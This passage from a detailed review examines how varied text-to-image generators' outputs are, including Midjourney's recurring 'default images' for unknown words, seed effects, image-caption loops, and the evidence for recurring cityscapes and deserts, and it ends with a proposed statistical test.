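They then tuned the model to vary people's perceived race across five categories, and tested it by generating 16 pictures for each of 200 prompts about occupations. An independent classifier labelled the pictures. A balance score, which would be 1 if all five categories were equally common overall, rose from 0.494 to 0.771. Tuning with a reward that scored each picture separately raised it only to 0.521. PickScore, the aesthetic score and the prompt-match score all rose slightly, so the pictures became more balanced without getting worse. On FLUX.1-dev the balance score rose less, from 0.387 to 0.581.

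Variety *within* each prompt improved much less than these figures suggest. All five categories appeared in 19% of the 16-picture sets, up from 9%, compared with the 86% expected if categories were selected evenly at random. Much of the overall improvement therefore seems to come from different groups being overrepresented in different occupations. A user who enters a single prompt would often still get pictures skewed towards some groups.

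The method also needs someone to decide in advance what should vary and how to score it. It can't produce a kind of picture that the original model never makes, which also follows from the formula for $p^*$, since a starting probability of zero stays at zero. All the results come from automatic classifiers, so people might judge the variety differently.

This kind of correction may be necessary because an ordinary reward can remove variety that the original model had, even without any instruction about race. In an audit that Xu describes, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) found that optimising pictures towards ImageReward or HPS led a classifier to label more than 80% of the Black subjects as White.

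Some developers now advertise variety. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues describe a series of models designed for "wide aesthetic diversity". Krea offers a Raw model, which it recommends as the starting point for further training, and a faster Turbo model for everyday use. Outsiders could measure how much variety the later training stages remove by running both models on the same open-ended prompts, although the difference would reflect distillation as well as any tuning.

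## Unrelated prompts that return the same picture in Midjourney

The experiments on guidance, distillation and tuning mostly concern how much one prompt's images vary. Default images recur across prompts, so finding them takes many unrelated prompts rather than many seeds. Simonen and colleagues looked for them in Midjourney, an image generator that people use through its website or the chat service Discord, in a study presented at CHI 2026, a conference on human–computer interaction. The study's two main parts are a small test with prompts chosen to be hard to interpret and a search through about 758,000 images made by users.

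### Ten default images from 130 prompts

For the small test, the team wrote 130 short prompts that someone might plausibly enter but that Midjourney might not recognise:

- 20 rare or invented names, such as "Shelan Creswell"
- 20 altered words, such as "Greagoft"
- 20 web addresses, such as "www.quora.com"
- 20 Finnish words and 20 Tagalog words, such as "hevonen" (horse) and "gubat" (forest)
- 20 abbreviations or strings of letters, such as "bcd"
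- 10 "glitch tokens", strings such as "rawdownload" that are known for making language models behave oddly

Midjourney 6.1 made 520 images, four for each prompt, with the settings for artistic flair and random surprises at zero. Two of the researchers then sorted the images by eye and found ten default images. Four show women, and the team named them Lady-Birdhead, Standing-Lady, Mirror-Lady and Headpiece-Lady. The other six are Floating-Head, Growth-Face, Psychedelic-Eye, Eagle-Circle, Animal-Bush and Fantasy-Castle. People, birds, clouds, trees and flowers recur throughout, sometimes merged into a single creature.

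Lady-Birdhead is a portrait of a woman with a bird where her hat would be. The species of bird varies between prompts, but the composition hardly changes. The paper's plausible but untested explanation is that the model learned from the many portraits of women in feathered hats and renders the feathers as a whole bird.

Some of the prompts are more alike than they look. Ten of the altered words begin with "Grea" and the other ten with "Shutta", and every web address begins with "www." Text encoders usually split unfamiliar words into pieces, so "Greagoft" and "Greavorn" could have similar embeddings. Matches between categories are better evidence that unrelated prompts return the same picture. The project page by Simonen and colleagues shows similar pictures for "kinkku" (Finnish for ham), "bcd" and "www.tumblr.com", three prompts with almost nothing in common.

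### What the shared seed explains

Every prompt in the small test used the same seed, 123456. According to Midjourney's *Seeds*, the system picks a new seed at random unless the user locks one. The four images for a prompt differ, so they must start from different noises, but all 130 prompts presumably used the same four.

This matters because, if two prompts $c_1$ and $c_2$ have little influence, then

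$$G(x_T, c_1) \approx G(x_T, c_2)$$

for the same starting noise $x_T$, even if other noises would lead to thousands of different pictures. Suppose Midjourney ignored all 130 prompts and drew one of 1,000 equally likely scenes each time. With random seeds, 520 images would show about 406 different scenes. With one locked seed, they would show only four scenes, each repeated 130 times. The test could therefore produce striking repetition in a system with no favourite pictures at all. The fact that it found ten default images rather than four suggests that the words still had some influence.

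Pictures generated from the same noise can look alike even when the model interprets the prompts correctly. Several papers report this, including *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), which describes colours and poses that carry over from the noise regardless of the prompt. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) tested eight seeds in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and found that each placed objects in its own part of the frame, across eight kinds of object and eight backgrounds.

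The largest study of seeds, *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024), made 46 million images with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL-Turbo. Some seeds tended to give greyscale pictures and others a white sky, whatever the prompt. A classifier was also more than 99.9% accurate at identifying which of 1,024 seeds had produced an image, but it may have relied on traces that people can't see, which makes that figure less relevant to visible repetition.

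When Simonen and colleagues changed the seed but kept the prompt, they got different default images that shared some motifs, though they write that one might not associate the images with each other. They conclude that locking the seed is the best way to produce default images. The project page and a caption in the paper both describe default images as consistent across seeds, but the fuller account supports this only for broad motifs, such as portraits mixed with plants or animals.

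A better test would run all 130 prompts with the same set of, say, 40 seeds and compare pictures from different prompts, both when they share a seed and when they don't. If only the pictures with a shared seed look alike, the likeness comes from the noise. If pictures with different prompts and different seeds also look alike, the model tends to produce certain pictures. The same comparison with ordinary prompts would show how much likeness to expect anyway.

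### Style words, longer prompts and older versions

The team also ran four other small tests. Adding "oil on canvas" or "in the style of cubism" to "kinkku" changed the style but not the motif. When the researchers put an unknown word into a longer prompt, Midjourney usually drew the words it recognised instead of the default image. Versions 6.0 and 6.1 gave very similar default images for the same prompt. Versions 5.1 and 5.2 gave more surreal or abstract ones, though floating objects and portraits merged with plants or animals were still common.

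The most informative of these tests combined several unknown terms. Prompts with two such terms still produced default images, but prompts with all 20 from one category rarely did. It seems likely that each term has a weak effect and that these effects add up. If the terms gave the model no direction, 20 of them should have had as little effect as one.

### Searching users' images

The second part of the study avoids most of the seed problem, because users normally leave the seed random. Simonen and colleagues collected 6.3 million prompts from four public Midjourney channels on Discord. They removed exact duplicates and prompts of more than 25 characters, which left 189,432 prompts, about 3% of the total. With four images each, that made 757,728 images, dating from July 2022 to March 2025. The search then worked as follows:

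1. CLIP turned each image into an embedding.
2. Software compared every pair of images made by the same major version of Midjourney.
3. A clustering algorithm started with single images and kept joining the closest groups until no two were within a cosine distance of 0.1. The team kept groups of at least three images.
4. The software merged clusters that were still very similar, using a threshold of 0.9 for the similarity between their average embeddings.
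5. A word filter removed clusters whose prompts shared a word. For a cluster with $M$ prompts, it found the most widely shared word $w$ and computed

$$L = \max_w \frac{\text{number of prompts containing } w}{M}$$

   If $L$ was 0.5 or more, the cluster was out. Five similar images would fail if three of their prompts contained "dragon".

6. A meaning filter caught related prompts with no words in common, such as "dog" and "labrador". It turned the prompts into text embeddings and removed the cluster if their average similarity was above 0.3.

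This left 4,715 clusters containing 36,243 images. Half of the clusters had five images or fewer, and the largest had 100. Each cluster must contain at least three different prompts, because with only one or two, some word would appear in at least half of them.

The clusters include portraits, intricate cityscapes and dream-like scenes. Some show a person walking up an endless staircase or road, a town on a floating island, diffuse patches of colour, or what looks like the same person again and again. Versions 3 and 4 shared some motifs. Default images from earlier versions tended to be simpler or more abstract, and those from later versions more intricate. The paper doesn't report how many clusters show each motif.

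None of the ten default images from the small test appeared in the user data. Simonen and colleagues expected this because the users' seeds were mostly random. Only 51,712 of the images came from version 6.1, so a rare scene could easily be missing. But if Lady-Birdhead were a general response to unknown words, it should have appeared at least occasionally among nearly 13,000 short prompts. Its absence is further evidence that it depended on seed 123456.

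### How strong the clusters are as evidence

Images can be within a CLIP distance of 0.1 without being near-copies. In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), SDXL images for "a person with a disability" and "a person with mobility impairment" had an average CLIP similarity of 0.90, which is a distance of 0.1. In an earlier test, twenty images of a single ordinary prompt were 0.122 apart on average. The clusters therefore probably contain pictures of the same kind of scene more often than near-identical pictures, and the merging step makes the clusters even looser.

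The meaning filter may also let through prompts that mean the same thing in different languages, because its text-embedding model was trained mainly on English and language-detection software labelled only 47% of the prompts as English. If three users asked for "horse", "cavallo" and "cheval" and all got horses, their images could pass both filters even though each image matched its prompt. The word filter, as described, would wrongly discard a real default image if most of its prompts contained "the".

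Chance must account for some of the small clusters. The software compared about 57 billion pairs of images, so a few images would look alike even if Midjourney had no defaults. Running the same search on prompts with clear, unrelated subjects and counting the clusters it finds would help estimate how many are due to chance. The researchers instead chose their thresholds by inspecting the results of more than 100 settings, and the paper reports no error rate for the finished method. In smaller experiments, the largest clusters were stable across several settings, which makes them the most convincing.

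Simonen and colleagues report that the clusters hold 4.84% of the images, though their counts give 4.78%, a trivial difference. They warn that the figure isn't an estimate of how common default images are on Midjourney. It covers only short prompts and depends on the thresholds, and more than half of the images came from versions 1 to 4.

No single picture dominates, since even the cluster of 100 makes up at most about 0.3% of the images from its major version. The user data suggests that Midjourney has many weak defaults that each recur occasionally, rather than a few scenes that it returns whenever it can't interpret a prompt.

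### Do users mind?

Simonen and colleagues also asked 48 people to rate four images from 1 (strongly dissatisfied) to 7 (strongly satisfied). Each image came with a prompt, but for two of them the team had secretly replaced part of the prompt with an altered word before generating the image.

| Prompt shown to participants | What Midjourney received | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| A woman with a black raven on her head | "Greagoft" instead of "raven" | 4.9 |
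| A prompt that included "leaves and flowers" | An altered word instead of "leaves and flowers" | 2.6 |
| A descriptive prompt | The same prompt | 4.6 |
| A prompt known to trigger default images | The same prompt | 2.4 |

The paper gives the replacement for "leaves and flowers" as "Shuttastfr" in one place and "greagoft" in another. This probably doesn't affect the ratings, since participants saw neither word.

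People were clearly unhappier with the second and fourth images than with the other two. But each condition had only one image, so the ratings may reflect those particular pictures rather than the conditions. The raven image did well because it looked almost as if a raven could be there. A woman with something on her head is also close to the Lady-Birdhead motif, so this prompt may have been unusually easy to satisfy by accident. The statistical test treated the ratings as independent, although the same 48 people rated all four images.

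No survey participant saw the same default image for several prompts, so the survey measures dissatisfaction with a poor match between image and prompt more than with repetition. Someone using Midjourney may not notice that an image is a default. For example, the prompt "modernika" produced a default image that could pass for a portrait of a fantasy character called Modernika.

### A fallback for weak prompts

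Simonen and colleagues propose that the model falls back on default images when a prompt contains an unknown word. They compare the model's internal space to a landscape in which familiar concepts are hills that attract the sampler. An unknown word doesn't lead to any of these hills, so the model uses generic visual patterns from the plains between them.

In the guidance formula, if an unknown word barely changes the noise prediction, guidance has almost nothing to amplify, and the picture should resemble what the model draws from the same noise with no prompt. Outsiders can't measure that change inside Midjourney, but anyone could measure it in an open model and compare the pictures.

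These prompts probably trigger default images because they give the model little visual direction, rather than because their words are unfamiliar. The team looked for its prompts in a search tool covering 5.8 billion captioned web images, and favoured those that were absent or rare. Midjourney's training data is private, though, so the search can't establish which words the model had seen. "www.facebook.com" must be common on the web, but it doesn't describe a scene. Abstract phrases such as "absolute ownership" also often triggered default images in early trials, even though both words are familiar.

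Midjourney's own design could produce the same pattern. *Midjourney 5.1* (Willison, 2023) quotes the company's announcement that version 5.1 was "more opinionated (like V4)" and much easier to use with short prompts. Midjourney's *Version* says that the Raw setting removes default styling in version 8.1, and lists Raw as available in version 6 too. The small test set "stylize" to zero, but Raw isn't among its listed settings. Open models usually draw badly without a prompt, whereas many of Midjourney's default images look like finished paintings or fashion photographs. This suggests that styling or preference tuning shapes these default images, even if weak prompts trigger them.

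Simonen and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden prompt rewriter could also be adding the recurring scenes. Urman and colleagues had trouble identifying a rewriter's effect in other commercial systems, because a detail appearing in both the rewritten prompt and the picture didn't prove that the rewriter had caused it. Simonen and colleagues do rule out Midjourney's moderation as a cause, reasoning that it only accepts or blocks a prompt.

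### Other systems and newer versions

No published study appears to have applied the clustering method to another system. The nearest test is in *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, where Fraser (2026) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make 16 images for each of 354 strings, nearly all of them nonsense. Each string's score is the share of its images whose closest match, among all 5,664 images, came from the same string. The score would be about 0.003 if matches were random and 1 if the string had a distinctive picture of its own.

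| Strings | Number | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpronounceable consonants | 50 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Random pronounceable strings | 100 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Invented words built from suggestive English sounds | 200 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Known words, including "mushroom" | 4 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

For at least half of the random pronounceable strings, no more than one of the 16 images had its closest match among images of the same string. This fits the idea that many unknown strings produce pictures from a common pool. But Fraser used the same 16 seeds for every string, so the closest match may often have been an image made from a different string with the same seed. The score also doesn't show whether any particular scene recurred.

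Some invented words did produce distinct images. "Snudgeoid" consistently gave robots, "crashax" gave off-road vehicles and "broomix" gave a character in the style of French and Belgian comics. Fraser attributes this to the sounds, and excluded "crashor" and "groomus" because they contain real words. However, "crashax" and "broomix" contain "crash" and "broom", so familiar word parts could also explain those results. Either way, a word that a model has never seen can still influence the image, so unfamiliar words don't always produce a default image.

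Simonen and colleagues excluded Midjourney version 7 because it adapts images to each user's tastes. They predict that newer models will produce fewer default images as their vocabulary grows, but nobody seems to have tested this. Version 8.1 later replaced version 7 as the default, and version 8.2 replaced 8.1 on 24 July 2026, according to *Midjourney V8 Prompting* (Crosley, 2026). Version 8.1 requires users to set up a personalisation profile, so a new study would have to check whether two people who enter the same word the model doesn't know get the same default image.

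## Futuristic cityscapes and deserts: how strong is the evidence?

People who use image generators often complain about two recurring scenes, futuristic cityscapes and deserts. Supporting this complaint requires different evidence for each of three claims, that cities recur, that those cities look futuristic, and that deserts recur. The complaint also implies that these scenes appear when the prompt didn't ask for them. A gleaming skyline drawn for "a city in 2100" wouldn't count as a default image, because the system is following the prompt.

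The most direct evidence would be a count of how many images show a city or a desert when a system is given many prompts that leave the setting open. No published count of this kind was found, either for unrequested deserts or for prompts such as "the future", "a landscape" or "another planet". One may exist, but the available evidence is indirect.

### Unrequested cities

The closest thing to a count of unrequested cities comes from a July 2023 article in The Conversation, which describes more than 100 Midjourney images generated from media job titles such as "journalist", "news analyst" and "fact-checker". The prompts didn't mention a place, but all the people appeared among skyscrapers and other large city buildings. Repeating the prompts after six months gave largely the same results.

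This is good evidence that Midjourney put journalists in cities at the time. But all the prompts were about one line of work that people associate with cities, so they don't show that a plumber or a sleeping cat would get the same background. The article compares the images with the share of the world's population that lives in cities, which is only slightly more than half. A fairer comparison would be with where journalists work, or what photographs of them usually show. The images also weren't futuristic, as they were full of typewriters, printing presses and oversized vintage cameras.

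Simonen and colleagues also found clusters of cityscapes among Midjourney users' images, but gave no count for them.

The rest of the evidence is mostly personal impressions, and they don't agree. One Midjourney user wrote on an online forum that the system seemed to default to "very generic landscapes" or women's faces when asked to illustrate blog posts. The user was writing from memory, gave no count, and didn't say that the landscapes were deserts. The same user got better results with someone else's prompts. Science News Explores' *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes* quotes the media scholar Roland Meyer, who sees DALL-E defaulting to "a strange kind of 1950s middle-class suburbia". Both could be right about the systems they used, but people remember striking pictures better than dull ones, so such impressions are a poor guide to how often a scene appears.

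### Seven hundred loops of drawing and describing

A study in the journal *Patterns* is much larger and has had more press attention. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected an image generator to a model that describes images, and left them to run without human input:

1. A language model used random words to write one-sentence descriptions of scenes. Over 2,000 rounds, a search procedure replaced the least distinctive descriptions with more unusual ones, which left 100 varied prompts.
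2. SDXL drew a picture from each prompt, using default settings and a guidance strength of 7.5.
3. LLaVA, a model that takes images as input, described the picture "in vivid, artistic terms" and in no more than 50 words.
4. SDXL drew the next picture from that description. Each loop ran for 100 rounds.

The team ran the 100 prompts at seven temperatures, which made 700 loops. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into LLaVA's choice of words.

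The original subject usually disappeared. One loop began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved on to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room. The final captions had an average cosine distance of 0.85 to 0.87 from their starting prompts, depending on the temperature. The starting prompts were about 0.90 from each other on average, so a final caption was only slightly closer to its own starting prompt than two unrelated prompts were to each other.

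The size of the changes levelled off after about 20 rounds, but the captions kept changing. Successive captions were still about 0.13 apart at low temperatures and 0.22 apart at high ones. In a few longer runs, a loop sometimes stayed with one scene for a long time and then moved to another.

The team then sorted the 700 final captions into 12 clusters and gave each a loose description:

- *Interiors and buildings:* formal interiors, gothic cathedral interiors, pompous interior design, palatial interiors, and rustic architectural spaces
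- *Outdoor scenes:* lighthouses by the sea, urban night scenes with atmospheric lighting, villages and countryside, and natural landscapes and animals with dramatic lighting
- *Other subjects:* sports and action, industrial and vintage themes, and domestic scenes and food

One of the 12 clusters shows cities, and the team doesn't describe them as futuristic. None of the descriptions mentions deserts, though the cluster of natural landscapes could include some. The paper gives no cluster sizes, so the share of loops that show urban night scenes is unknown. If anything, the list supports a claim about grand interiors, which make up four of the clusters.

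Press coverage made the result sound more general than it was. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025) calls the clusters styles, although most are kinds of subject. Fortune (2026) presents the results as evidence of what generative AI systems "naturally produce" when they run autonomously. This description is closer to what the team did, but few people run image generators autonomously.

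### How much the twelve clusters show

The number 12 is less informative than it looks. The team used k-means, an algorithm that divides a set of embeddings $e_i$ into $k$ groups $S_1, \dots, S_k$ and tries to make the total squared distance from each embedding to its group's centre $\mu_j$ as small as possible:

$$W(k) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{i \in S_j} \lVert e_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

The user chooses $k$, and the algorithm returns that many groups even if the embeddings are spread out evenly. To choose $k$, the team used the elbow method, trying many values and looking for the point after which adding another group no longer reduces $W$ by much. That point is often hard to identify.

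When Hintze and colleagues clustered each temperature separately, the method mostly found 15 to 20 groups, but it found only 12 when they pooled all the captions. They take this to mean that loops at different temperatures end in the same places. That could explain why the pooled number isn't much higher than the separate ones, but not why it is lower. If 100 captions really fall into 15 distinct groups, adding 600 more can't reduce the number of groups. So 12 is better read as a convenient summary than as the number of scenes the loops can reach.

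The measured drift doesn't establish convergence either, because 100 loops could all move far from their starting points and still end in 100 different places. The pictures are better evidence, since bridges, lone trees and rooms with three tall windows appear repeatedly among the 100 final images at one temperature. Some convergence is therefore probably real, but the abstract's phrase "nearly identical visuals" is too strong for results that include pictures of both sport and food.

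It is also unclear how much of the convergence comes from the image generator. A second experiment combined four image generators with four describing models and ran 40 loops for each pair. The choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variance in how much the captions changed from one round to the next. The choice of image generator explained 0.2%, the particular pairing of the two explained another 0.8%, and about 85% was unexplained.

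These percentages measure the size of each change, not which scene a loop reached, so they don't show that the describing model determined the scenes. The describing model also writes the captions that the team measured, so it influences the result more directly. The image generators were similar, as they were SDXL, its predecessor Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two models based on SDXL's design. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to attribute the recurring scenes to the image generator alone. LLaVA had instructions to be vivid and artistic, so it may have kept adding phrases like "dramatic lighting", which SDXL then followed.

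The biggest obstacle to applying the results to ordinary use is that a loop can amplify a very weak tendency. Suppose that in each round, a caption without a city has probability $a$ of leading to one with a city, and a caption with a city has probability $b$ of losing it. If no loop starts with a city, the share of loops with one after $n$ rounds is

$$\frac{a}{a+b}\Big[1 - (1-a-b)^n\Big]$$

If, for example, $a$ were 1% and $b$ were 3%, a city would appear in 1% of loops after one round, 14% after 20 and 25% after 100. In normal use, with one prompt and one picture, the same system would produce an unrequested city only 1% of the time. Loops may therefore be a good way to detect weak tendencies, but the share of loops that end in a scene is a poor measure of how often users see it.

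### Prompts that name a country or a city

Other studies are closer to ordinary use because they make each image directly from a written prompt. *AI's Blind Spots* (Beneduce, Luca and Lepri, 2026) used FLUX.1 [schnell] and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to generate photorealistic street-view photos of every US state, every state capital and simply "USA", with 150 images per prompt from each model. It measured the distance between the "USA" images and those for each place using the FID formula with DINOv2 embeddings. Lower values mean two sets are more alike.

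| State | Distance from "USA", FLUX.1 [schnell] | Distance from "USA", Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 332 | 1,006 |
| Illinois | 414 | 414 |
| New Mexico | 1,700 | 2,342 |
| Nevada | 1,803 | 3,132 |
| Utah | 1,813 | 2,713 |
| Arizona | 1,971 | 3,353 |
| Hawaii | 2,595 | 3,140 |

On both models, images of the four desert states are all far from images of "USA", and Arizona is the farthest of all 50 states on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. This is evidence against deserts as a default, at least for this prompt. The models could produce distinctive images of these states when the prompt named them, and FLUX.1 [schnell] made the four similar enough to form their own cluster.

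Beneduce and colleagues conclude that both models reduce "USA" to a stereotype of a big city. That is plausible, but their evidence doesn't fully support it. The prompt asked for a street view, which partly accounts for the built-up scenes. They also measured distances between sets of images instead of counting how many showed cities, and a state's set can be far from the "USA" set partly because the state's images vary more.

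The rankings don't closely follow city size. On FLUX.1 [schnell], the five capitals closest to "USA" were Madison, Raleigh, Jackson, Nashville and Little Rock, while Denver came 18th, Atlanta 19th and Phoenix 39th. This pattern suggests an ordinary American downtown more than a metropolis of skyscrapers, and nothing in the results indicates that the streets were futuristic.

A request for a particular city can also give narrow results. In *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, a 2026 conference paper, Liu, Janowicz and Karimi gave several OpenAI systems the prompt "Generate an image of Vienna" in 30 separate sessions each. The main landmark in GPT Image 1's pictures was St Stephen's Cathedral in 97% of cases and another church, the Karlskirche, in the rest. The effective number of landmarks, calculated as one divided by the sum of the squared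 shares, was 1.07.

Newer systems weren't consistently less varied than older ones. GPT Image 1.5 was among the most varied when the score treated similar types of landmark as partly the same. DALL-E 2, the oldest, did best on a score that ignored similarity and gave more weight to common landmarks, but a third of its pictures had no identifiable landmark.

The systems that rewrote the prompt also tended to name a wider range of landmarks in the rewritten prompts than they showed in the pictures. The comparison is imperfect because Liu and colleagues compared the first landmark in each text with the one in the foreground of each picture, but it suggests that the rewriter wasn't the only source of the repetition.

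The Vienna result is close to prompt-specific collapse, but only in the choice of landmark. It can't support the claim about unrequested cities, because the prompt asked for a city. A request for Vienna produces a medieval cathedral, so these systems don't draw every city as a generic futuristic skyline.

### An armadillo in Utah

Evidence for recurring deserts is much weaker. The best-documented example is a single Midjourney picture that Goree discusses in *Why Does AI Art Look Like That?*. Researchers at Huawei generated it from the prompt "Armadillo" for GenImage, a collection of generated pictures. The animal stands in front of layered plateaus like those of southern Utah, where armadillos don't live. They are much more common in Central and South America, largely in rainforest, than in North America.

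According to Goree, image generators reproduce the world as people depict it, and people often draw armadillos in deserts. This makes the desert a conventional part of an armadillo picture, as water usually is in a picture of a duck. If so, the picture is a poor example of a default image, because a default desert would also appear behind animals and objects that people don't associate with deserts.

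Anyone could check this by counting the backgrounds in GenImage, which also contains pictures for other one-word prompts, such as "Crane". The count would show whether deserts appear mainly behind armadillos, camels and rattlesnakes or behind subjects of all kinds.

Open landscapes may also be more common because of how text-to-image systems tend to compose pictures. Goree shows pixel-by-pixel averages of many Midjourney images and many real photographs. The top third of the Midjourney average is blue around the edges, unlike that of the photographs, which suggests that Midjourney often puts sky above a low horizon. Deserts fit that layout, but so do beaches, meadows and snowfields.

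A prompt rewriter can also add deserts that the user didn't request, as with Urman and colleagues' prompts set in Saudi Arabia. Those deserts depended on the country in the prompt, so this too is a convention about a subject.

### Possible reasons for the impression

Science fiction and stock photography could explain why pictures of the future look alike when users ask for them. Kubota, Maruya and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops*, recorded eight groups at a Japanese science museum as they imagined future cities. Facilitators turned the discussions into prompts, mostly for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. One group's picture included drone-like flying vehicles that nobody had proposed, and the facilitator remarked that the system seemed to add them by itself when it drew the future.

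The opposite also happened in the same workshop. One group wanted many kinds of vehicle to share the road, and an early picture showed them, but in a later version the street was full of cars like today's. Kubota and colleagues analysed the discussions and didn't count such details, so we can't tell from the workshop which kind of change is more common.

*AI images for dreaming or ghosting?*, an opinion piece on Utrecht University's website, suggests a cultural reason why generated images of the future might look familiar. It draws on the critic Mark Fisher, who argued that attempts to picture a better future tend to recycle old dreams. An image generator trained on the resulting pictures would presumably recycle those dreams too.

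There is better evidence for a related convention, the depiction of artificial intelligence as a humanoid figure. AI as Normal Technology's *Generative AI models generate AI hype* describes a small test from soon after Stable Diffusion's release. For each of four prompts about artificial intelligence, more than 90% of 20 pictures contained humanoid figures. On the stock photography site Shutterstock, 11 of the first 20 results for "artificial intelligence" contained humanoids or robots. The model therefore seems to have exaggerated a convention that was already common in stock photography. It is uncertain by how much, because the first 20 search results aren't a random sample of stock photographs and nobody knows how closely they match the training data.

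When the prompt used "machine learning" instead, the robots disappeared. If futuristic cities also come from associations with the prompt's wording, they should be common for "the future" or "innovation" and rare for prompts without such associations. That would explain why some requested scenes look futuristic, but not why cities appear whatever the prompt.

If many people ask for futuristic cities, public galleries will fill up with them, and visitors who don't see the prompts may wrongly conclude that the systems produce them by default. The evidence for this explanation is thin. *Best Prompts for Text-to-Image Models and How to Find Them* (2022) tested its method on a list of image descriptions that included a futuristic city centre with a maglev train and a futuristic city on Mars. Such requests therefore seemed worth testing in 2022, but the list doesn't measure how often users made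 them.

Aesthetic scoring is a third possible explanation, since LAION's predictor favoured cityscapes in WikiArt. But most of the top-scoring cityscapes were traditional street scenes, so this is weak evidence for a bias towards futuristic cities. There is even less evidence for a bias towards deserts. Comparing the predictor's scores for pictures of deserts with its scores for forests and coasts of similar quality would help test for one.

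### How to test for an excess of one motif

A direct test wouldn't be difficult or expensive. It would go roughly as follows:

1. Write 200 short prompts in three groups. Most should suggest no particular setting, such as "a woman laughing" or "a lost key". A second group should ask for an open-ended place, such as "a landscape". A third should contain suggestive prompts, such as "the future" and "another planet". Report the groups separately, because a desert is a reasonable picture of another planet but an odd one for a lost key.
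2. Choose several current models, including at least one with downloadable weights. Switch off any prompt rewriter or save the text it produces.
3. Make five images per prompt on each model, and use each seed only once per model to avoid the shared-seed problem in the small Midjourney test.
4. Define the motifs in advance. A cityscape might be a picture in which several large buildings dominate the setting, and a futuristic one might also need buildings or vehicles that don't exist today. Include comparison motifs such as forests, beaches and grand interiors.
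5. Have at least two people label the images without seeing the prompts or the names of the models, and report how often they agree.
6. Find a reference rate by having the same people label real photographs that fit the same prompts. Mix these photographs in with the generated images.

The reference rate matters because some cities should appear. Many photographs of people laughing have a street behind them, so a rate of zero would be as unrealistic as a rate of 90%. If a model's training data is public, the testers could also label training pictures whose captions resemble the prompts. This would show whether cities appear more often in the model's outputs than in those training pictures, or about as often.

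Here is an invented example of the calculation. Suppose that one model shows a cityscape in 58 of 200 images, a rate $p$ of 29%, and the reference rate is 8%. If the images are independent, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.29 \times 0.71}{200}} \approx 0.06$$

The rate is then 29%, give or take 6 points. Even the lower end, 23%, is far above 8%.

Images from the same prompt usually aren't independent, though. If the first picture for "a man on the phone" has a skyline, the next one probably does too, so it adds less information than a picture from a new prompt. With $m$ images per prompt, the effective number of images is roughly

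$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ measures how alike images from one prompt are in whether they show a city. It is 0 if they are no more alike than images from different prompts, and 1 if every prompt either always or never gives a city. The table uses the same 58 cityscapes in 200 images and assumes that $\rho$ is 0.5.

| Prompts | Images per prompt | Effective number of images | Margin of error |
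|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 6 points |
| 40 | 5 | 67 | 11 points |
| 20 | 10 | 36 | 15 points |
| 5 | 40 | 10 | 28 points |

With 20 prompts, the interval runs from about 14% to 44%, so the excess over 8% still looks real. With five prompts, it runs from about 1% to 57%, and the same 58 cityscapes no longer show an excess. The formula is also unreliable with so few prompts. Prompt-specific collapse makes the problem worse because it pushes $\rho$ towards 1. A model that repeats itself on each prompt must therefore be tested on more prompts to determine whether it also repeats itself across them.

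The reference rate also has a margin of error. If it came from 16 of 200 independent photographs, the difference would be 21 percentage points, plus or minus 7 if each image had its own prompt, or plus or minus 15 if the images came from 20 prompts.

The testers should also publish the number of cityscapes for each prompt, because the same total can come from very different results. If there were 20 prompts with ten images each, six prompts about office life and commuting could produce all 58 cityscapes, which would suggest a convention for depicting a few subjects. Two or three cityscapes from almost every prompt would be much better evidence that the system defaults to cityscapes.
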